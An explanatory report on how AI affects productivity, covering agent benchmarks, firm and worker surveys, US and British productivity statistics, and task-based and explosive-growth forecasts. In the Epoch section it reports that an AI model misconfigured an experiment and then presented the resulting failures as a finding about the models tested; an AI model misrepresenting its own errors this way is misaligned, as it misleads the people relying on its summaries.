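Even a genuine speed-up on one task can leave much of the job unchanged. METR (2026) uses this formula to convert a coding speed-up into a gain in a researcher's total output:

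gain = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as choosing experiments or interpreting results.

If a researcher spent half the week coding and now codes three times as fast, the formula gives these results:

| How coding and other work combine | σ | Total output multiplied by |
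|---|---|---|
| Needed in fixed proportions | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hard to substitute | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Easy to substitute | 2 | 2.0 |

METR tries a range of values because nobody knows which is right for AI research. All of these gains depend on the assumption that the researcher divides the week between coding and other work in the best possible way.

### Agents that do whole projects

Agents that complete a whole project would avoid many of these problems, because a client could accept or reject the result. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Each agent received the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would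 find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A rise of this size can make agents worth using even though they still fail on most projects. For example, a client might pay freelancers $200 a project, but be able to have an agent try each one first for $25, including the cost of checking its work (both prices are invented).

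| Agent's success rate | Agent attempts on 100 projects | Freelancers for the failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2.5% | $2,500 | $19,500 | $22,000 |
| 41.3% | $2,500 | $11,740 | $14,240 |

The agent would have lost the client money in 2025 but would save the client 29% now. If checking costs $83 or more per attempt, though, the client would be better off using freelancers for everything.

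Epoch AI's tests of agents on its own office work look much less favourable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which staff judged AI by the standards they apply to a human colleague. The test included six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In Hong's November test, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard for an employee.

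An AI that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones and somebody has to find its mistakes before fixing them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which could have misled a manager who read only the summary.

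The two sets of results are compatible. A freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with something the client can inspect, whereas Epoch's tasks also require an agent to find relevant background, learn a house style from examples and decide what is worth doing. The index leaves out work that needs ongoing discussion with a client or a team, which takes up much of an employee's week. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) similarly considers the model as good as an expert at many computer tasks but well behind people at others, and notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

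The index also counts an agent that completes 41% of projects as succeeding 41% of the time, but an employer would not keep someone whose work was unacceptable 59% of the time. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, models could keep failing its test while doing more and more of Epoch's work.

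### Forecasting what shops will sell

Businesses used prediction software long before generative AI, so machine learning has to beat it to add anything. Many shops forecast sales by exponential smoothing, which updates a running average:

new forecast = a × latest sales + (1 − a) × previous forecast

With a set at 0.2, a shop that expected to sell 100 loaves and sold 120 will forecast 104 for the next day.

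*M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) reports the results of a contest in which thousands of teams predicted 28 days of sales at ten Walmart stores, for individual products and for larger groups. The winning team combined many machine learning models based on decision trees, and its error was about 22% lower than that of the best standard method, a version of exponential smoothing. But only 7.5% of the teams beat that older method.

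The advantage was also much smaller, at a few per cent, for forecasts of single products in single stores, where daily sales are largely random. Shops need those forecasts to decide how much of each product to stock.

In an invented example, a retailer with sales of $50 million holds $1 million of spare stock in case demand is higher than forecast, which costs it $200,000 a year. If the spare stock it needs is proportional to its forecast error, a 22% smaller error saves $44,000 a year and a 3% smaller error saves $6,000. Both savings are less than 0.1% of sales.

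### What firms and pay records show

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They chose 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, software development and teaching. Users estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. When the researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, they found no effect on either in any occupation, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

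That doesn't rule out a 3% gain in productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3–7% of the time saved turned into higher pay. At 5%, a worker who saves 3% of the week earns 0.15% more, which is too little for the study to detect. Its findings are strong evidence against large early changes in pay and working hours, but they provide little evidence about output, and they cover chatbots from before agents were widely used.

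Executives report small effects too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet nearly 90% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year.

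*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze and colleagues, 2026), a slightly later survey of nearly 750 American executives, was more positive. Firms reported gains in labour productivity and expected larger ones in 2026. But the gains executives perceived were larger than those implied by their firms' revenue and employment. The researchers think revenue may be slow to catch up. Executives may also overestimate the effect of AI, as the developers in METR's study did. Both surveys came out before the models of late 2026.

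### How a 15% gain becomes 0.3%

A firm can benefit from AI and still honestly report no effect. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 40,000 hours in total. Of these employees, 200 spend 40% of their week on one task, which comes to 3,200 hours. AI helps them do 15% more of that task per hour, so each unit takes 13% less time. This saves about 420 hours a week, or roughly 1% of the firm's total.

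| Step | Hours gained per week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who does the task uses AI | 417 | 1.0% |
| Only 70% of them use it | 292 | 0.7% |
| Checking takes back a quarter of the time saved | 219 | 0.5% |
| Half of the remaining time goes into useful work | 110 | 0.3% |

The largest loss comes before the first row, because the task takes up only 8% of the firm's working time. AI is still a good investment for the firm. If it costs $30 a month for each of the 140 users, the firm pays $4,200 a month and gains about 480 hours, worth $24,000 at $50 an hour. But an executive would struggle to notice a 0.3% gain when sales rise and fall by several per cent for other reasons.

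How widely a firm uses AI can matter more than how well AI does any one task. If AI tripled the speed of the same narrow task instead of raising it by 15%, the firm would gain 1.4% by the same calculation. A 15% improvement across half of the firm's work would give a gain of 1.7%.

Workers could probably use AI much more widely than they do now. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of American occupations. People make little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with predicted savings. The savings are estimated from simulations in which a language model plays the worker, which are much weaker evidence than a trial. The usage figure also covers only one company's models.

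The simulations are more useful for identifying obstacles. Apart from work that a chatbot can't do at all, such as handling physical objects, the main obstacles were private information that workers aren't allowed to share with it and company software that it can't access. A better model would not remove either obstacle by itself. Firms would have to connect AI to their own systems and decide which data it may use. The time this takes is one reason for the gap between what AI can do and what firms report.

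## Do national productivity statistics show an effect yet?

National productivity statistics do not yet show a clear effect. Output per hour in the United States has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, but the pickup began before ChatGPT came out and only brings growth back to its average since 1947. Productivity has risen quickly in the industries that make and sell AI, but there is only weak evidence of gains in the industries that use it. The statistics also leave out some of AI's benefits, but this can hide a pickup only if they now leave out more benefits than they used to.

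### The latest figures

US labour productivity was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. The bureau had first estimated the increase at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
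| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The 1995–2004 average comes from an August 2026 essay by Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The 2024 figure comes from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, and the 2025 figure comes from Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*. The bureau had first estimated the 2025 figure at 2.2%.

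Recent productivity growth is 0.9 percentage points above the average for 2007–2019, but that period includes the financial crisis and a slow recovery. Recent growth is only 0.2 points above the average since 1947.

Manufacturing has contributed little to productivity growth. Its productivity fell 0.1% over the latest year and has grown 0.3% a year since 2019. But productivity at non-financial corporations rose 5.0% over the latest year, so people could use the same release to argue that productivity is stagnating or booming.

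### Have the gains begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, argued in February 2026 that the statistics did show an effect. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that he thought US productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. His argument drew on a jobs report that had lowered the estimate of employment growth in 2025. If fewer workers produced the same output, output per worker must have been higher.

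He was right about the revision. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. But a rise from 1.5% to 2.1% is well short of a doubling. Productivity also grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, although businesses were using more AI.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagree with him in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects changes that came before generative AI was widely used. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, so the dispute is mostly about timing. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

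Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. The unusually high rates at which Americans changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic might explain the initial rise. AI could have started to contribute since then, but growth didn't rise again in 2025, as it should have if AI had added to whatever raised it in 2022. Either AI's contribution was small or the earlier cause was fading as AI's contribution grew.

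The best evidence of an effect so far comes from research on software. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software and software research contributed about 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, half of the 2% average. Growth was 1.2 points faster than in the previous five years, and they attribute half of that increase to software and software research too. But most of this software is not generative AI, and the period studied starts five years before ChatGPT.

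Officials at the Federal Reserve's regional banks have been cautious. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change…*, Musalem (2026), who heads the St. Louis Fed, reported a 25% probability that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate comes from a model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. Musalem credits much of the recovery to investment in many kinds of automation, which firms made because labour and other costs were rising. The third-quarter surge would presumably raise the probability, but one quarter is a small part of the evidence.

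### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. Comparing industries in the same years removes some of the influence of recessions and interest rates, which affect all of them.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that American industries with more AI had faster productivity growth. However, a few industries accounted for most of the national pickup, and differences in AI adoption explained little of it. Syverson also found a positive link between AI adoption and acceleration in productivity, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception was retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot despite little use of AI. The correlation is more than twice as large without retail, but he acknowledges that dropping the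 one industry that doesn't fit is risky when there are so few in the analysis.

The industries that use AI most already had faster productivity growth before they adopted it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorted US industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the trends in all the groups had changed little over time. A widening gap in growth between the groups would be stronger evidence of an AI effect.

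In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, government economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) also find that AI is associated with higher productivity in their main model, but the result is less robust in an alternative one.

The most striking figures come from the US information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The sector's output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The sector's growth has averaged 7.7% since 2010, so only about 6 percentage points of the latest rise are unusual.

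The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but the bank's data imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for about 7% of output. Six extra points of growth there would add roughly 0.4 points to national growth, or somewhat less at current prices, because information services have become relatively cheaper. This would be a large contribution for one sector, but it is a single year's growth, and some of it may come from selling AI and renting out computers rather than from using AI to work better.

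British data show a similar concentration. Sandra Batten, an economist at the Bank of England, compared industries' contributions to annual productivity growth in 2010–19 and 2023–25. The contribution from computer programming and consultancy rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points. Information services, which include cloud computing, reduced growth in the first period but added 0.06 points in the second. Office administration and business services also improved, but finance reduced growth despite its heavy use of AI.

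Across all the British industries, those that had adopted more AI tended to increase their contributions more. Adoption explained only about 10% of the differences between them, and a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time if no real one existed. Batten describes the result as a correlation and does not claim that AI caused it. She also points out that computers first raised productivity in the industries that made them, and only later in those that used them. The British figures fit the first part of that pattern, but this does not guarantee later gains in the industries that use AI.

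### Why the national figures can't settle it yet

Quarterly productivity figures swing widely, and statisticians often revise them heavily. The figures are annualised rates, meaning how much productivity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. The first-quarter revision in this table comes from Quartz (2026).

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
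| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

These revisions average about 0.8 points, slightly more than the rise in growth since the 2010s. A revision to one quarter changes the full year's growth by only about one-fourth as much, so annual comparisons are more reliable.

Weak hiring makes the figures harder to interpret. Over the latest year, output rose 2.6% but hours worked rose only 0.2%. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that higher productivity could explain why employers added just 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter. Weak hiring could also raise average productivity. For example, if two shops each use 100 hours of work a week, and one produces $60 an hour while the other produces $40, their average output is $50 an hour. If the weaker shop cuts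 its hours to 90, the average rises about 1%, to $50.53, even though neither shop produces more per hour.

A recovery from a slump can have a similar effect. Firms often keep more staff than they need when sales fall, so when sales return they can produce more without hiring.

Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it. If a hypothetical company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. National productivity also rises if the people doing the work produce more per hour than the average worker. Soto and colleagues found that software and computers contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributes almost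 all of the third quarter's growth in investment to AI.

By contrast, a surge in the fees that businesses pay AI companies doesn't raise GDP by itself. If a bank pays $1 million a year for a useless chatbot, the AI company adds $1 million to GDP, but the bank adds $1 million less because its costs have risen and its sales haven't.

Even a real gain could be too small to see. The direct effect of AI on national productivity is roughly:

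gain = share of working hours that use AI × share of time saved in those hours

If workers use AI for 6% of their hours and it saves a quarter of that time (both figures invented), productivity rises by 1.5%, or 0.5 percentage points a year over three years. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some estimates assume people put all the time they save to productive use. If they use only half of it that way, the gain falls to 0.25 points a year.

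National growth fell by 0.9 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. If growth typically differs from its average by about 1 point, the uncertainty in an average over n years is about 1/√n points. Economists usually want an effect to be about twice the uncertainty before they rule out chance.

| AI's contribution, points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 4 |
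| 1.5 | about 2 |

A real test would need even more data, because nobody knows exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. National figures therefore can't rule out a modest effect, but they are evidence against a very large one. At its peak, information technology added 1.5 points to productivity growth. If AI were adding as much, and other sources still contributed 1.5%, the 2007–2019 growth rate, productivity would be growing at 3.0%. It grew 2.1% in 2025 and 2.4% in the latest year, so an effect that large is possible only if the other sources of growth have weakened sharply.

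### Prices and quality

National accounts have no separate entry for AI, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures it only indirectly, through its measure of software capital (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026, *AI and the rise of software investment*). If statisticians miss improvements in software quality, they understate output and productivity.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) argues that official price indexes do not capture the fall in AI prices. Haskel (2026), a co-author, puts the fall at 30% after adjusting for quality. If that is a yearly rate and the indexes miss all of it, official statistics understate growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This assumes that AI services make up about 0.36% of the economy, a rough share based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that prices are falling much faster,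 in which case the error could be as much as 0.9 points.

Much of the error also cancels out in GDP, because many of the buyers are businesses. When statisticians understate an AI company's output, they also understate how much AI its business customers use as an input, and so overstate the value those customers add. The error remains in GDP only for AI that is sold to consumers, governments or foreigners, or that counts as investment.

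AI can also lower prices in the industries that use it. Suppose a law firm goes from drafting 100 contracts at $1,000 each to 120 at $800. Its revenue falls from $100,000 to $96,000. If the price index doesn't capture the discount, the firm's output appears to fall by 4% when it has risen by 20%. If the statistics missed a price fall of 2% a year across a tenth of the economy, they would understate annual growth by up to 0.2 percentage points. They do pick up some of these savings, since *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found lower prices in industries that use more AI.

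### Free services

GDP mostly leaves out the value people get from using free chatbots. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *2026 Workshop on Using GDP-B to Measure the Economy* (2026) discussed ways to estimate such benefits, including experiments that measure how much people value a service.

The benefits of free AI could be large for users but small relative to the economy. In an invented example, if 100 million Americans each got $20 worth of benefit a month, the total would be $24 billion a year, or 0.08% of GDP. If that benefit built up over three years, it would add about 0.03 percentage points a year to growth. At $100 a month, it would add 0.13 points.

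However, little of this belongs in a measure of business productivity. When a chatbot helps someone repair a washing machine at home, the repairer's fee drops out of GDP, but the repairer also works fewer hours, so output per hour may not change much. When people use free AI at work, GDP already includes any extra output they sell.

### Uncounted investment

Intangible capital may cause the largest error in measured productivity. The error follows the J-curve pattern, in which statistics understate productivity while firms reorganise around AI, then overstate its growth once the new procedures start to raise output.

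If American firms spent $3 on training and reorganisation for every $1 they spent on AI (an invented ratio), the uncounted investment would be about 1.1% of GDP. If that investment had grown from nothing over three years, it would have lowered measured growth by almost 0.4 percentage points a year. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that such errors could build up for more than a decade and exceed 10% of measured productivity.

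Cloud computing creates a related problem for comparisons between industries. Two otherwise identical insurers might each have sales of $100 million and buy $40 million of supplies. If one owns its AI servers, it contributes $60 million to GDP. If the other rents them for $2 million a year, the rent counts as another purchase and reduces its contribution to $58 million. The renter looks 3% less productive even though its employees do the same work. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that this treatment makes industries that use AI look less productive and AI providers look more profitable. It changes the national total little, but it may partly explain the weak links between AI use and productivity in the industry studies.

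### Has the error grown?

Statisticians also missed some of the benefits of earlier technologies, so missing some today does not by itself mean that growth has picked up more than the figures show. Measured productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in the 2010s to 2.2% now. If statisticians understated growth by 0.5 points in both periods, true growth rose from 2.0% to 2.7%, which is the same increase of 0.7 points. If the error has since grown from 0.5 to 0.8 points, true growth rose from 2.0% to 3.0%, an increase of 1.0 point.

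The claim that the error is growing is older than generative AI. After a discussion between the economists Larry Summers and Glenn Hubbard, Fortune's *The Productivity Paradox* (2015) concluded that statisticians were probably missing more of the gains than before.

Economists would have to subtract the uncounted benefits that AI replaces to show that it has increased the measurement error. Many questions that people now ask a free chatbot would once have gone to a free search engine, so only the difference in value is new. Employees who reorganise a firm around AI might otherwise have reorganised it around online sales, and official statistics would have missed much of that work too. Uncounted investment is the error most likely to have grown, because firms' spending on AI has risen fast, but nobody has measured how much other reorganisation AI has displaced.

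## How large do economists and forecasters expect the effect to be?

Most published estimates of how much AI will add to US productivity growth over the next decade fall between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points a year. The top of that range is close to what information technology added at its peak. Some researchers think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year if AI learns to do nearly all human work. Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI improves, but there is no evidence yet that they have underestimated its effect on the economy.

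### From one task to the whole economy

Hulten's theorem also applies to single tasks. The percentage gain to the economy is roughly the percentage saving on a task multiplied by that task's share of all costs.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write his calculation as the product of four numbers:

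gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

gain over ten years = 19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% = 0.7%

A task is exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. On these estimates, AI would actually change only 4.6% of the economy and save about 15% of the total cost of that work.

A 0.7% gain in total factor productivity over ten years is 0.07 percentage points a year. Labour productivity would rise somewhat more, because firms invest more when their capital becomes more productive. Dividing 0.07 by labour's share of 57% gives labour productivity growth of 0.12 points a year, the figure that Haskel and Corrado quote for Acemoglu. Estimates in the research they cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 points.

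Two of the four inputs look too low now. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which calculated the share of visual tasks worth automating at the costs of the time. In the same study, that share rises to about 50% within ten years if costs fall 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halve every year. Using 80% would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 0.25 points a year.

The 27% figure is the average result of two early experiments, in which AI helped customer support workers by 14% and professional writers by 40%. Both used systems that are now several years old.

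### Why a 175% gain is not a 175% saving

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, starts from Acemoglu's framework and reaches a gain of about 20% in ten years, 28 times as large. His calculation has three inputs:

gain over ten years = 19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = 19.9%

The 175.1% comes from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali randomly gave them one of 13 AI models or no AI, and paid them a fixed amount for each acceptable piece of work. People with AI earned 81.3% more of this base pay per minute. Each year of progress in the models also cut the time people took by about 8%. Merali assumed that this would continue and used the result after five years to represent the decade:

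1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751

He also left out the 23%, because running AI costs very little compared with a professional's wages. This table shows how much each change matters:

| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% |
| The same, with all exposed tasks worth automating | 3.1% |
| The same, with 175.1% in place of the 27% saving | 19.9% |
| The same, with 175.1% converted into a saving of 64% | 7.2% |
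| A 64% saving, with 23% of exposed tasks worth automating | 1.7% |

Replacing 27% with 175.1% multiplies the result by 6.5, and leaving out the 23% multiplies it by 4.3. But 175.1% can't be a cost saving, because no saving can exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the original time (1/2.75), a saving of 64%. For small gains, the productivity increase and the time saving are nearly the same. Resolving 14% more problems an hour, for example, means spending 12% less time on each.

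The correct figure depends on what people do with the time they save. If they produce the same number of reports and use the saved time for other work, the economy gains about 7%. If reports become cheaper and customers buy enough extra ones to keep total spending on them the same, the gain is about 11%. Merali's 20% is right only if workers produce 2.75 times as many reports and every extra one is as valuable as the first.

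Even the lower figures are extrapolated from results in three professions to every exposed task in the economy. The tasks studied took 26 minutes on average. AI helped much less with those that required several steps and outside software, and the increase in base pay for those tasks could have been due to chance.

There also seems to be a limit on how much AI improves the quality of people's work. On a seven-point scale, people without AI averaged 3.5 on analytical tasks, and people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. The best models scored above 6 working alone, so people using them made the output worse. Firms might therefore gain little quality from better models unless they change who does the work.

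### Estimates between the extremes

Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and his labour share of 57%, but assumed that 60% of tasks are exposed to AI, that 50% of those are worth automating, and that automating them saves 40% of labour costs. The result is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Other values from the research they reviewed give results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Their main estimate may be too high, because it combines a very broad definition of exposure with savings measured in programming, writing and customer support, where AI helps a great deal.

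They made a second estimate from history. European productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s as electricity spread, and American productivity growth rose by 0.8 points in the late 1990s with information technology. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. They attribute the whole of each rise to the new technology, regardless of other possible causes.

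*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model analysis, estimates that 40% of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share. Arnon and Acemoglu used the same ratings of how much of each task AI could do. In those ratings, tasks of which AI could do 50–90% get a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do only half of such a task, so he left these tasks out. Arnon included them and counted each as 70% exposed.

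Arnon kept the 23% and assumed savings of 25%, rising to 40% over several decades. He expects AI to add the most to growth in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points, and to have raised output by a total of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. His model leaves out new products, changes in quality and faster research.

In the OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) calculated the gain industry by industry. Instead of the share of work worth automating, they used the share of firms that will use AI in their core work, which they expect to reach between 30% and 60% in the United States by 2034. The low figure assumes that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and the high one as fast as mobile phones. With savings of 30%, they estimate that labour productivity would grow 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster in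 the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points faster in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services are a smaller part of the economy.

*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects that AI will add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth across 65 American industries.

| Estimate | Part of the economy AI changes | Saving on that work | Added growth, points a year |
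|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 9%, rising to 15% | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.2 at its peak |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Merali, with a 64% saving | 20% | 64% | about 0.7 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and Britain | varies by industry | 30% | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) |

The estimates in the table differ most on how much of the economy AI will change. The highest share is more than six times the lowest, compared with about 2.6 times for the savings.

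Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations from 2025 would have taken a professional without AI. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80%. If every firm adopted such a system over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a forecast.

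This calculation is weak evidence for a large effect. It leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation, and it relies on Claude to judge its own usefulness. Adhikari (2026) points out in *The AI Productivity Gap* that people also choose to use Claude where they expect it to help. He reports that Anthropic later lowered its estimate to 0.7–1.2 points, after allowing for failed tasks and work that AI doesn't speed up.

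Two forecasts not in the table fall near opposite ends of the usual range. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. The economist Jonathan Haskel puts the gain in labour productivity at up to 1 point in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract for his 2026 talk, MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*. His estimate uses trends in investment in software and other intangible capital, so it doesn't depend on a list of tasks exposed to AI.

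### The case for explosive growth

The task-based estimates assume that AI makes existing work cheaper while people continue to do most of it. The effect could be far larger if AI replaced people in nearly all work, including research. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three arguments that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, which they call explosive growth.

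The first concerns doubling an economy's inputs. Today, a country that doubles its machines does not double its output, because it still has the same number of workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, building more computers and robots would increase labour as well. More AI researchers would also improve technology. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises total factor productivity by about 25%, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Doubling everything would then multiply output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. The economy could reinvest the extra output and grow faster each time.

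The second argument works even if technology stands still. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an artificial worker must be for the economy to grow 30% a year just by building more of them:

cost of one artificial worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

They estimate that hardware matching the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000. An economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is a normal rate for a rich country. That share would rise to about 32% if the hardware cost $30,000 per worker, and to about 75% at $100,000. Nobody knows precisely how much computing the brain does, and the estimate also depends on AI software using hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

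The third argument is that automating many jobs quickly would produce a short burst of growth. If automation eventually made the economy ten times larger, growth would average 33% a year if the change took eight years, but only 8% if it took thirty.

Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and customers who prefer to deal with people. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

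*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, found the same mechanism in many theoretical models. If AI automates both production and research, higher output leads to more ideas, which raise output again. The models describe what would follow from complete automation but don't show that it is coming.

### Why the slowest work sets the pace

The main reply is that output depends most on the tasks AI can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. For example, a hospital that can analyse scans instantly can't treat many more patients if it still has the same number of nurses.

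In their model, people can't easily replace one kind of task with more of another. If doubling the relative price of a task changes the relative amount people use by about 30%, which economists call an elasticity of one half, the model's production equation reduces to a simple formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of work that AI speeds up, weighted by its value, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. The amount of other work stays the same.

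| Share of work made faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does half of the work, making the AI another ten times faster adds little to output. Raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output tenfold, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic, because people whose work AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks. If AI did half of the work instantly and everyone who used to do it switched successfully to the other half, output would quadruple instead of doubling.

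Computers are the best historical example of a technology improving enormously without speeding up economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the American economy kept growing by about 2% a year.

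The formula explains part of this. Jones puts software at 2% of GDP, so even unlimited amounts of it would raise output by only about 2% if its uses stayed the same. Information technology added far more than that over four decades because firms kept finding new tasks for it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept using better machines for tasks already automated, their total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. The estimate relies on ChatGPT to identify the tasks firms automated each year, an approach the economists call "heroic".

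On this evidence, AI's effect on growth depends more on how many new tasks it takes over than on how much better it gets at the ones it already does.

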